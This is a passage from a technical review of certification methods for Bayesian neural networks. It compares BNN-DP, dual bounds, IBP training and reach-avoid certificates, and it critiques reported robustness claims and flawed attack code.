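| 1x128 | 0.0145 | 0.0091 | 0.0131 | 0.0065 | 0.0041 | 0.0045 |
| 1x256 | 0.0137 | 0.0082 | 0.0090 | 0.0081 | 0.0043 | 0.0046 |
| 1x512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 | 0.0048 |
| 2x64 | 0.0073 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 |
| 2x128 | 0.0062 | 0.0028 | 0.0035 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| 2x256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
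| 3x64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| 3x256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

BNN-DP certifies at least as large a perturbation as the dual in every row, and it does so for the whole posterior.

The published tables show that BNN-DP improves on the dual, but by less than Adams and colleagues claim in their introduction. They claim an average improvement of 93% in the certified lower bound on Fashion-MNIST, with around three orders of magnitude less computing time. Averaging the ratios in the table gives an improvement of 78% at five standard deviations and 62% at three. (On MNIST, the average at five is 91%.) The reported times for Fashion-MNIST are 22.1 seconds for BNN-DP and about 760 for the dual, a factor of 35. The largest factor for any of the image datasets is about 150.

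For small convolutional networks, the dual certified larger radii than BNN-DP. On Fashion-MNIST with one convolutional layer, the dual reached ε = 0.00122 at three standard deviations, while BNN-DP reached 0.00065. On CIFAR-10, the best radius was 0.00021 for the dual and 0.00011 for BNN-DP. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the dual covering a smaller part of the posterior as networks grow.

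These radii are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a certificate with a smaller ε doesn't cover any other image that the file format can store. This applies to every network in the table with three hidden layers, to all the convolutional ones, and to the two-layer networks that Berrada and colleagues tested at ε = 0.001. The certificates still cover tiny changes made before the image is digitised, but they provide little assurance against attacks on stored images.

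### Neither method certifies P_safe

Both methods average over the networks at every layer, which discards the information needed for $P_{\text{safe}}$. Checking whether a sampled network is safe throughout $T$ requires keeping its weights fixed while the input varies. The average at each input can't be used to tell whether the same networks fail at every input or different networks fail at each one.

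Averaging an indicator function that is 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it isn't gets closer to $P_{\text{safe}}$. The minimum of this average over $T$ is the quantity from the second section for an adversary who must choose the input before the network is drawn. This minimum is never smaller than $P_{\text{safe}}$, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, but a lower bound on it may not be a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. Berrada and colleagues consider the minimum a more practical property than $P_{\text{safe}}$ because BNNs predict by averaging.

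### Approximating the network by Gaussian processes

BNN-DP uses the fact that a neuron's input is Gaussian once the previous layer's values are known. Another approach approximates the distribution of the entire output by something Gaussian. If the layers are infinitely wide and the weights are independent and identically distributed, the network's output is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A trained network of finite size meets neither condition.

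*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows how to approximate a Bayesian neural network by a mixture of Gaussian processes with a proven error bound. The weights don't have to be identically distributed, and the user can make the error as small as desired at a finite set of input points.

If the mixture is within Wasserstein distance δ of the BNN's output distribution at some input, their mean outputs differ by at most δ and each averaged softmax probability by at most about 0.36δ. The mixture would then certify the averaged prediction at that input without relying on random samples.

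The guarantee covers only a finite list of points, but an adversary can choose any point in $T$. Extending the guarantee to all of $T$ would require a limit on how fast the averaged prediction changes between the listed points, and the points would have to be close enough together for that limit to be useful. For an MNIST image, even a grid with two values per pixel has about $10^{236}$ points. The paper applies its error bound to a different problem, choosing a prior over the weights so that the network behaves like a given Gaussian process. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a robustness certificate based on this approximation.

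## Are Bayesian networks robust by themselves, and can they be trained to be certifiable?

Most of the networks in the previous sections were trained in the ordinary way, and the valid proofs for them cover only small perturbations. This would matter less if averaging over a posterior protected a BNN by itself. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that it does so in an idealised limit, at least against attacks that follow the gradient of the loss.

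### Slopes that cancel

The argument concerns the data manifold, the set of all inputs that the data distribution can produce. Most points in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images are noise rather than handwritten digits, so the manifold probably has far fewer than 784 dimensions.

With unlimited data and infinitely many neurons, a fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so an attack has to move the input off it. The data don't determine the output off the surface, and different networks slope in different directions there. For any network with slope $v$ at the attacked point, Carbone and colleagues construct another with the same outputs on the surface and slope $-v$. Both fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have the same posterior density, and their slopes cancel when averaged over the posterior.

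For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, all data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, and the correct output is $x_1$. Let the networks be $f(x) = x_1 + a x_2$ with a standard normal prior on $a$. The data contain no information about $a$, so its posterior is still standard normal. A single network with $a = 2$ is easy to attack by changing $x_2$, but the averaged prediction is $x_1$ whatever $x_2$ is.

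The 2020 theorem is about the gradient of the loss, which makes it weaker than it looks. A smooth, non-negative loss has a minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is zero for every network, Bayesian or not, and no cancellation is needed. The argument is informative only about the gradient of the prediction.

There is also a gap in the proof, because the existence of a mirror image for every network does not guarantee that the two groups of networks have equal posterior probability. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version of it for the prediction. They use the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors is a Gaussian process. Its mean prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs $x_i$,

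$$m(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where the kernel $K$ measures similarity. Suppose that $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$ and that the data surface is a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If $v$ is a direction perpendicular to the surface, the slope of $m$ in that direction is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because $v$ is perpendicular to every training input. This holds for any amount of data. Unlimited data are needed only to remove the slope along the surface.

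For classification, their theorem covers the average raw score, which can rank the classes differently from the averaged softmax probabilities. A symmetry argument extends the result to these probabilities. Reflecting the input space across the surface changes neither the training inputs nor the kernel, so the posterior is the same after a step of $t$ off the surface as after a step of $-t$. Every posterior average that is smooth in $t$, including the averaged softmax probability, therefore has zero slope at $t = 0$.

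| Assumption | What it is needed for | What the experiments have |
|---|---|---|
| The data surface is linear (2022 proof) | All training inputs are perpendicular to the same directions | Images, whose surface is probably curved |
| Unlimited data | Zero loss on the whole surface, so no slope along it | 60,000 training images |
| Infinite width | A perfect fit, mirror-image networks and the Gaussian process limit | 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer |
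| Exact posterior with a suitable prior | Equal probability for opposite slopes | Variational inference or a finite HMC chain |

Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved surface if only nearby training points influence the prediction. They tested finite networks on data from the line $x_1 = x_2$, which satisfies the linearity assumption. With 512 hidden neurons, averaging reduced the mean slope off the line, but not to zero. It was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network. The slope along the line was above 1 in all cases.

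### Why a zero slope is no certificate

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would describe the slope at a single point, whereas a certificate has to cover the whole ε-ball. One kernel that satisfies the assumptions is $K(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2)$. For a point $x$ on the surface and a step of length $t$ perpendicular to it,

$$m(x + tv) = e^{-t^2/2}\, m(x).$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is zero, but the prediction falls by 10% at $t = 0.46$ and by 39% at $t = 1$. In a regression task with a tolerance of 10%, an adversary with ε = 0.5 would succeed.

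An attack that first jumps to a random point in the ball, as projected gradient descent (PGD) often does, would find a slope to follow in this example. Carbone and colleagues' claim that the theorem makes any gradient-based attack ineffective is therefore too strong. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that don't use gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues tried one, ZOO, which estimates slopes by querying the BNN. It was much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks, but this doesn't prove that BNNs are robust.

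In practice, the average also comes from a finite sample. In the example with $f(x) = x_1 + a x_2$, the average slope of 50 sampled networks is typically about 0.14. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full-length step however small the slope is. Both papers acknowledge this problem.

### Attacks that did worse than random noise

Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs on 500 images with ε = 0.1, using 250 posterior samples per image. As a baseline, they raised or lowered each pixel by 0.1 at random. The table shows the percentage of images that the BNN still classified correctly.

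| Network | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

They take the first row as evidence that the gradient vanishes. But random changes within ε are also adversarial perturbations, and these made the HMC network misclassify 15% of the digits. Its accuracy against an adversary therefore can't exceed 85%, and the 97% accuracy under PGD only shows that PGD was a poor attack here.

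Feng and colleagues looked for the cause in the published code and found three problems:

- The code averages the gradients of the individual networks' losses, but it should take the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. In the example above, moving a distance $t$ off the line raises the average squared loss by $t^2$ without changing the averaged prediction at all. An attack guided by the average loss can therefore waste its effort.
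- The code applies softmax twice. A BNN already outputs probabilities, and standard attack software treats them as raw scores. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% then looks like 23%.
- The raw scores are so large that many gradients become exactly zero through numerical error, so the attack doesn't move.

With these errors corrected, PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 2.2% and the variational network's to 0.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 97.0% and 93.8% in the table, because the new attack appears to use ε = 0.3, three times the original perturbation. The re-test shows that attacks can break these BNNs, but not how much of the robustness originally reported at ε = 0.1 was an artefact.

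Feng and colleagues attribute the same figures to both papers, but Bortolussi and colleagues report lower ones (87.6% under FGSM and 86.4% under PGD, again at ε = 0.1) for a different HMC network with 91.4% accuracy. Bortolussi and colleagues also link to a separate code repository, and the code excerpts that Feng and colleagues print come from the 2020 repository. But the attack formula in both papers includes the averaged loss gradient, so at least that criticism applies to both. Feng and colleagues object that the theory for the infinite limit, which they don't dispute, doesn't explain the experiments.

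They found similar errors in other claims of robustness. Smith and Gal (2018) had reported that dropout networks could detect adversarial images by their uncertainty. Their code clipped the noisy comparison images to the range 0 to 1 although pixel values ran up to 255, which made these images nearly identical. Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021) had proposed a penalty term to make BNNs more robust, but their attack targeted a single randomly drawn network instead of the average and used a step size thousands of times larger than ε.

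### What accuracy is left

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs with four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and function-space variational inference, which compares distributions over outputs instead of weights. Their PGD attack takes 40 steps with 10 posterior samples per step. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. The network is a small convolutional one for the first two datasets and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for CIFAR-10.

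| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | not tested |
| Dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Mean-field variational | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
| Function-space variational | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |

The BNNs did no better than the ordinary networks. These perturbations are large enough to break practically any network without special training, so a small advantage wouldn't show in the table. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried smaller values of ε. Accuracy at these values varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, but they saw no marked advantage for BNNs.

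The appendix describes an HMC run on 10,000 MNIST training images with about 96% accuracy, which doesn't match the 99.3% in the table. According to the same description, the chain took 20 steps of size 0.001 per sample and kept 100 samples, so it may have explored little of the posterior. The experiment is strong evidence against the robustness of the BNNs that people can actually train, but it doesn't test an exact posterior.

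A BNN could still be useful if it were unsure about the inputs it gets wrong. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images equally, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Their strongest attack first changes the prediction and then lowers the uncertainty. Under this attack, the three approximate methods scored 17.5% to 27.3% on MNIST. HMC scored 60.2%, which is better than chance, although Feng and colleagues describe all methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41.3%.

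The last task was to recognise unfamiliar kinds of images, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the BNN confident about them. The BNN then tended to reject the real digits instead. HMC's score fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, and the other methods ended between 15% and 20%.

### A likelihood that includes the adversary

If Bayesian averaging doesn't provide robustness, training has to. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, change the likelihood, so that the posterior favours weight vectors whose networks are robust around the training points. The robust likelihood mixes the usual probability of the correct label at the training input with the lowest probability of that label in a ball around the input:

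$$p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,w) = \lambda\,\sigma_y(f^w(x)) + (1-\lambda)\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\eta}\sigma_y(f^w(x')).$$

Here η is the size of the perturbation during training, and λ sets the weight given to accuracy on unchanged inputs. Most of the experiments use λ = 0.25. Suppose network A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 at the original image and 0.4 at the worst point of the ball, and network B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. The ordinary likelihood is higher for A. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihood is 0.525 for A and 0.725 for B, so B gets more posterior weight.

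The general definition averages the worst-case probability over any distribution of perturbation sizes. The formula above is the case with two sizes, 0 and η. Wicker and colleagues also tried exponential and Rayleigh distributions, but these worsened the results of certified training.

The robust likelihood has been described as a well-defined probability, but its values over all possible labels usually add up to less than 1, because each label has its own worst input. If a two-class network's probability for the first label ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 in the ball, the worst cases are 0.6 for the first label and 0.1 for the second, which add up to 0.7. Assigning the missing 0.3 to an extra outcome, "no stable label", which never occurs in the training data, fixes this without changing the posterior.

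Feng and colleagues object that this is no longer Bayesian inference, because the result doesn't approximate the original model's posterior. That is true, but it does approximate the posterior of a different model, in which labels depend on the worst nearby point. A more practical concern is that the spread of this posterior no longer reflects only the uncertainty about the weights given the data. It also depends on η and λ, which the user chooses.

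### Training with interval bounds

Computing the exact minimum over the ball is too hard, so Wicker and colleagues replace it with a lower bound from IBP. The likelihood refers to a single weight vector, so this is ordinary IBP with fixed weights rather than the version for weight boxes. The resulting bounds on the scores give a lower bound on the true class's softmax probability, as with weight boxes. This lower bound is differentiable almost everywhere, which makes training possible.

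In variational inference, each training step becomes:

1. Draw a weight vector from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute the true label's probability at the original inputs, and its IBP lower bound over the ball.
3. Mix the two with weights λ and 1 − λ, and take the negative logarithm.
4. Add the divergence between the current Gaussian and the prior.
5. Update the means and variances by gradient descent.

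HMC needs only a change to its potential energy, the function that steers the chain towards probable weights:

$$U(w) = -\log p(w) - \sum_i \log p_{\text{IBP}}(y_i\mid x_i,w),$$

where $p_{\text{IBP}}$ is the robust likelihood with the IBP bound in place of the exact minimum.

Attacks could also estimate the minimum during training, but they overestimate it when they miss the worst point. Training then favors any network on which the attack fails, even one that has adversarial examples. The IBP bound can only underestimate the minimum, so a network with a high bound is certain to be robust at that training point.

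After training, Wicker and colleagues draw a fixed set of networks from the posterior and certify the set by averaging each network's IBP bounds, as in the section on sampling. The result holds with certainty for a system that always uses these same networks. The method doesn't use weight boxes, so it avoids the lack of posterior mass that undermines many box-based figures.

### Certified results on three datasets

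Wicker and colleagues compared five inference methods: HMC, Bayes by Backprop (the standard mean-field method), NoisyAdam and VOGN (two faster variational methods), and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary gradient descent passes through. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. On CIFAR-10, they used a small convolutional network and compared only SWAG, NoisyAdam and VOGN.

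Ordinary training produced Bayesian networks that could not be certified on any MNIST image at ε = 0.1, whichever inference method was used. Training against PGD raised accuracy under PGD to around 80% but still gave no certificates. Networks trained with IBP could be certified on up to 75% of the test images on MNIST and up to 73% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they could be certified on up to 50% at ε = 1/255, with an accuracy of around 60%.

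The jump from 0% to 75% exaggerates the improvement, because it depends on the chosen ε. On average, the largest ε that a linear-bound method could certify for each image was about twice as large after IBP training as after ordinary training. This maximum ε is the better measure of the improvement, because it doesn't depend on a chosen ε and doesn't test the networks with the same method that trained them.

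The certified perturbations are also smaller than those Feng and colleagues used in their attacks, by a factor of three on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, where both used ε = 0.1, no BNN with ordinary training kept more than 7% accuracy under PGD, while certified accuracy after IBP training reached 73%. The networks differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged loss gradient in this paper's attack code too. With this code, HMC has 40% accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST, but they would expect about 6% after correction. The errors don't affect the certificates, which don't depend on attacks. But the reported accuracies under PGD are probably too high, and the comparison with PGD training may be unfair because that training used a weakened attack.

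When Wicker and colleagues lowered λ from 0.75 to 0.25 on MNIST, the certified share for Bayes by Backprop rose by about 50 percentage points. Training with an η below the ε to be certified gave worse bounds, while an η much larger than ε made learning harder for some of the variational methods. For the main results, they set η 10% above ε and raised it gradually during training.

### The cost in accuracy

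The 2023 preprint by Wicker and colleagues shows how expensive this training can be. The task is to tell two kinds of traffic sign apart. With ordinary training, the BNN was 98% accurate but they could certify nothing. With robust training, accuracy fell to 72% (74% elsewhere in the preprint), and they report certifying 53.8% of 250 images at ε = 2/255. (That would be 134.5 images, so one of these numbers must be slightly off.)

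The error rate rose from 2% to 28% in exchange for protection against changes of two brightness steps per pixel. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust and, if the two signs were equally common, correct half the time. The certified share is only four points above that 50%.

Even this certified share is doubtful, because the weight boxes used to compute it together contain less than $10^{-550}$ of the probability mass of a Gaussian posterior. The loss of accuracy, however, doesn't depend on the boxes. It doesn't prove that robust training always reduces accuracy this much, since it was measured on one small network and one task, and the settings may have been unsuitable. But a sign classifier with 72% accuracy is too inaccurate to deploy, even if half of its decisions are certified.

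### Narrow posteriors

A certificate for a BNN is also less interesting if the posterior is very narrow. Suppose every weight of an MNIST network has a posterior standard deviation of $10^{-5}$. The input to a hidden neuron then varies by about 0.0001 between sampled networks, and the class probabilities typically vary by less than that. The sampled networks make practically the same predictions, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every image, and the averaged prediction is that of the mean network. A certificate for such a BNN is in effect a certificate for one ordinary network, which a standard verifier could provide with less effort.

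It is hard to see how the data alone could justify such a narrow posterior. For the best mean-field Gaussian approximation, the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of a weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{s_j^2} + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial w_j^2}\right],$$

where $s_j$ is the prior standard deviation and $E$ is the negative log-likelihood of the training set. For a weight between a hidden neuron and an output, each image adds at most $h^2/4$ to the second derivative of $E$, where $h$ is the neuron's value. With 60,000 images and values up to 10, the sum is at most 1.5 million. Unless the prior is itself very narrow, $\sigma_j$ is then at least 0.0008, which is 80 times larger than $10^{-5}$. A value of $10^{-5}$ would require typical neuron values of about 800. It is more likely to mean that the variances never moved far from a tiny starting value.

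Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that their variational networks were less robust than those trained with HMC because variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty. A network with a very narrow posterior behaves like an ordinary network. In their experiment with data on a line, assuming less noise narrowed the posterior, and the average slope off the line grew from 0.013 to 0.048. Cancellation requires networks that disagree off the data surface, so the narrow posteriors that are easiest to certify with boxes benefit least from Bayesian averaging.

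IBP training avoids boxes and could in principle work with a broad posterior. Wicker and colleagues report that it also improves uncertainty: their MNIST networks became less confident about images of clothing. But the formula they give for uncertainty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[-\sum_c \sigma_c(f^w(x))\,\log \sigma_c(f^w(x))\Big],$$

the average of the individual networks' entropies. It doesn't measure disagreement between networks, and an ordinary network can have a high value too. To measure disagreement, one would subtract this average from the entropy of the averaged prediction. For a BNN with standard deviations of $10^{-5}$ the difference is almost zero, so reporting it next to a certificate would show whether the certified network still has any Bayesian uncertainty. Batten and colleagues' two MNIST networks with broader posteriors are a step in this direction, but the perturbations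 there were at most a tenth of the size that Wicker and colleagues certified after IBP training for a fixed set of networks.

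## What can be certified besides the predicted label?

A BNN that gives uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs can be useful even where its labels aren't robust, because a system can pass the uncertain cases to a person. An attacker can target this safeguard by altering an unfamiliar input until the BNN's prediction becomes confident. Ruling out such attacks requires certifying the uncertainty, which the same methods can do with a different safe output set $S$.

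### Capping the confidence

Suppose someone shows a digit classifier a picture of a shoe. No label is correct, so the BNN should not be confident in any of them. In their 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues therefore let $S$ contain the probability vectors in which no class exceeds a cap τ:

$$S = \{p : p_i \le \tau \ \text{ for every class } i\}.$$

The averaged prediction stays uncertain throughout $T$ if the upper bound $D^U_i$ on each class's averaged probability is at most τ.

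The cap should apply to the averaged prediction, because a BNN can be uncertain even if each of its networks is confident. If half of the networks assign probability 1 to the shoe being a 3 and the other half assign probability 1 to it being an 8, both digits have an average probability of 0.5. With a cap of 0.6, the averaged prediction counts as uncertain, although $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. A lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ still limits the averaged prediction. If at least a share η of the networks stay below the cap τ throughout $T$, no averaged probability exceeds $\eta\tau + (1-\eta)$, which is 0.43 for η = 0.95 and τ = 0.4.

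In the Fashion-MNIST test mentioned earlier, Wicker and colleagues ran their digit classifier on 1,000 clothing images and set τ = 0.4. On the unaltered images, the BNN's confidence never exceeded about 0.25. They report certificates up to ε = 0.06 but no guarantee at ε = 0.10. Their plot shows the mean and standard deviation of the bounds, so 0.06 probably describes the average image rather than every image.

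For the BNN that distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign, they set τ = 0.55 and allowed changes of 2/255 per pixel:

| Unfamiliar input | Images tested | Reported as certified uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 400 | 398 |
| Nonsense traffic signs | 10 | 8 |
| International traffic signs | 10 | 9 |

The noise images are the least informative because a real camera rarely produces them. Ten images are too few to estimate a rate for either kind of sign.

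These figures have the same problem as the other results from narrow weight boxes. The formula treats weights outside the boxes as fully confident, so the boxes must hold at least two thirds of the posterior probability with ten classes and τ = 0.4, and at least 90% with two classes and τ = 0.55. At the stated settings, they hold almost none of a Gaussian posterior, so the formula can't produce these certificates.

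Even a valid certificate of this kind needs to be compared with results on familiar inputs, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability passes the test on any image. For the digits, Wicker and colleagues report that the true class's average lower bound stays above 0.5 up to ε = 0.075, so a cap of 0.4 would separate typical digits from typical clothing. The comparison is less clear for the traffic signs, because Wicker and colleagues count a sign as certified correct if the true class stays above 0.5. A sign whose probability stays at 0.52 therefore counts as both correct and uncertain, and we can't tell how many of the 53.8% of signs certified correct the BNN would be confident enough to decide without help.

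### When a person takes the uncertain cases

A system can act on its own if the highest class probability exceeds τ and otherwise ask a person, much like the simulated car that handed over control when its confidence fell. A certificate around an unfamiliar input guarantees that the system will still ask a person after any alteration within ε.

In operation, however, the system receives only the altered input $x'$, not the original $x$. It can still use a certificate by acting on its own only if a sound verifier proves that the top class's probability stays above τ throughout the ball of radius ε around $x'$. If the attacker changed the input by at most ε, that ball contains $x$. So if no class has probability above τ at $x$, the proof must fail, and the case goes to the person.

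However, the person also has to deal with every familiar input for which the proof fails. If the reported traffic-sign results were valid, this would be nearly half of the ordinary signs or more. Certification is also slow. It took about 25 seconds per MNIST image on one processor core and 34 seconds per traffic sign, which might be acceptable for sorting documents but not for driving.

An attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers by making ordinary inputs look doubtful. Preventing this requires the true class's probability to stay above τ throughout $T$, which is decision robustness with a higher threshold. The dual method of Berrada and colleagues instead measures detection by a guaranteed AUC over familiar and unfamiliar images, so it doesn't need a fixed cap.

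### Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, certify such sequences for a BNN that has learned how a system moves. Given the current state $x_k$ and an action $u_k$, the BNN predicts the next state:

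$$x_{k+1} = f^w(x_k, u_k) + \text{noise}, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

The policy $\pi_k$ chooses the action, and the noise is Gaussian. The system satisfies the reach-avoid property if it enters a goal region $G$ within $N$ steps and stays in a set $A$ of allowed states until then.

The probability of success follows from a backward recursion. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at time $k$. At the last step, $V_N(x)$ is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps,

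$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases}1 & x \in G\\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big] & x \in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This average has no closed form for a BNN, and there are infinitely many states. The method therefore divides the state space into small regions and computes a lower bound $K_k(q)$ for each region $q$. In its simplest version, the calculation for one region and one time step is:

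1. Choose a threshold $v$, such as the highest bound $K_{k+1}$ among nearby regions.
2. Draw weight boxes from the posterior, and propagate the region, the possible actions and the noise through each box.
3. Keep a box if every possible next state lies in a region with $K_{k+1} \ge v$.
4. Multiply the total probability mass of the kept boxes by $v$ and by the probability that the noise stays within its assumed limits.

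Step 3 is the box test for $P_{\text{safe}}$, with the region as $T$ and the states from which success is likely enough as $S$. If $H$ is the union of the kept boxes, $n$ is the number of state variables and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within its limits, then

$$K_k(q) = v\,\eta^n P(H).$$

For example, suppose there are four state variables, η = 0.99, and the kept boxes always hold 0.95 of the posterior. A region one step from the goal has a bound of $0.95 \times 0.99^4 = 0.91$. If all the kept boxes lead from another region to regions with at least that bound, that region has a bound of $0.91 \times 0.91 = 0.83$.

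One can also use the same recursion to improve the policy, by choosing the action with the highest bound in each region. In both versions of the work, the theorem for this step multiplies by the upper end of each range of success probabilities, which could overstate the result. The certification algorithm uses the lower end, which is correct.

### One network per journey or a new one at every step

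The recursion assumes that the system draws new weights at every step. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) state this assumption in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* and call it common in the literature. But a posterior normally describes uncertainty about one real system, whose behaviour doesn't change at random between steps.

Drawing new weights at every step can give a very different probability of safety from keeping the same weights throughout. Suppose that half of the networks predict a drift of one metre to the left per step and the other half predict one metre to the right, with a wall five metres away on each side. If one of these networks describes the real vehicle, the vehicle hits a wall at the fifth step. If the weights are new at every step, the drifts partly cancel, and the predicted probability of avoiding both walls for ten steps is 78%. A lower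 bound on that 78% would be correct for the model but useless for judging the vehicle's safety, because the vehicle's real probability of avoiding the walls is zero.

Redrawing the weights at each step can also be too pessimistic. If 90% of the networks succeed at every step and the other 10% always fail, a network drawn once and kept fixed succeeds over ten steps with probability 0.9, while redrawing the weights at each step lowers this to about 0.35. The guarantee would cover a fixed network if the recursion tracked which weights succeed over the whole journey, but it discards this information after each step.

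### What the reach-avoid experiments certified

In the 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues compared the bounds with simulated success rates for three agents, using only starting states near the goal. "Improved" policies are those they had adjusted to raise the bound.

| Task and agent | Simulated | Certified | Simulated, improved | Certified, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
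| Zigzag obstacles, car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Open space, hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

The improvement for the puck is the most convincing result, because the policy became both better in simulation and easier to certify. The simulations give only moderate evidence, since 100 successes in 100 runs show with 99% confidence that the success probability is at least about 0.955. The hovercraft's certified 0.971 would be stronger.

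Because of the noise factor, an average bound of 0.960 is possible only if these starting states were, on average, about one step from the goal. The puck has two position and two velocity variables, and the experiments used η = 0.99, so the bound can't exceed 0.961 one step from the goal or 0.923 two steps away. Wicker and colleagues also describe bounds close to 1 for states that seem to be around ten steps away, where the formula allows at most 0.67. Raising η to 0.9999 would lift that limit to 0.996, but the propagation would then have to cover noise of 3.9 standard deviations instead of 2.6.

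Obstacles made the bounds much looser. Directly behind one obstacle, the certified probability was 0, although simulated runs from there reached the goal. The abstract mentions problems with more than ten dimensions, and the introduction mentions a car with 25. For that car, the experiment on the bound's settings certified a single step, and the requirement was that the action not move the car away from the goal. The 2021 experiments also used Gaussian posteriors, so their bounds depend on boxes that hold most of the posterior mass.

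The longer 2023 version avoids that dependence in its main experiments by using HMC. The BNN models a point mass that has to move around obstacles. It takes four state variables and two action variables as inputs and has 50 hidden neurons and four outputs, giving 554 weights and biases. Wicker and colleagues report that, on the hardest benchmark, using their bound to choose actions more than quadrupled the number of certifiable states and more than tripled the average certified probability, compared with a policy learned only from data.

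This takes a lot of computation because there are so many regions. Each is 0.02 wide in position and 0.08 in velocity, so there are about 160,000 per unit of floor area. Testing 100 actions with 250 sampled networks in each of these regions takes four billion propagations per time step. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a faster computer could handle only a few more variables.

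### Safety without a time limit

A lower bound on the probability of success is not enough for a system that runs indefinitely. If a controller draws new weights at every step and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time, it is almost certain to fail within ten million steps. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that failure be impossible.

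Lechner and colleagues use a BNN as the controller and assume that the system's dynamics are known exactly and noise-free. A Gaussian posterior can't meet the safety requirement in general, because extreme weights produce extreme actions. They look for a box around the posterior mean in which every network is safe, and then change the BNN to reject weights outside the box.

To test a box, they encode it as a mixed-integer linear program. The products of uncertain weights and activations looked like an obstacle to this, but for a box there is a simple solution. If a weight $w$ can take any value in $[a, b]$ and the activation $z$ is not negative, then $wz$ can take exactly the values that satisfy

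$$az \le wz \le bz.$$

Both limits are linear in $z$, so the program doesn't need $w$ as a variable. Activations are never negative after a ReLU. Inputs may be negative, so the encoding splits them into positive and negative parts. Lechner and colleagues prove that the constraints have a solution if and only if some network in the box is unsafe, so the test is both sound and complete.

The same encoding could replace the looser bound propagation when testing boxes for $P_{\text{safe}}$. It would take much longer, and for convolutional networks it would no longer be exact, because it would let a shared weight have a different value in each place the network uses it.

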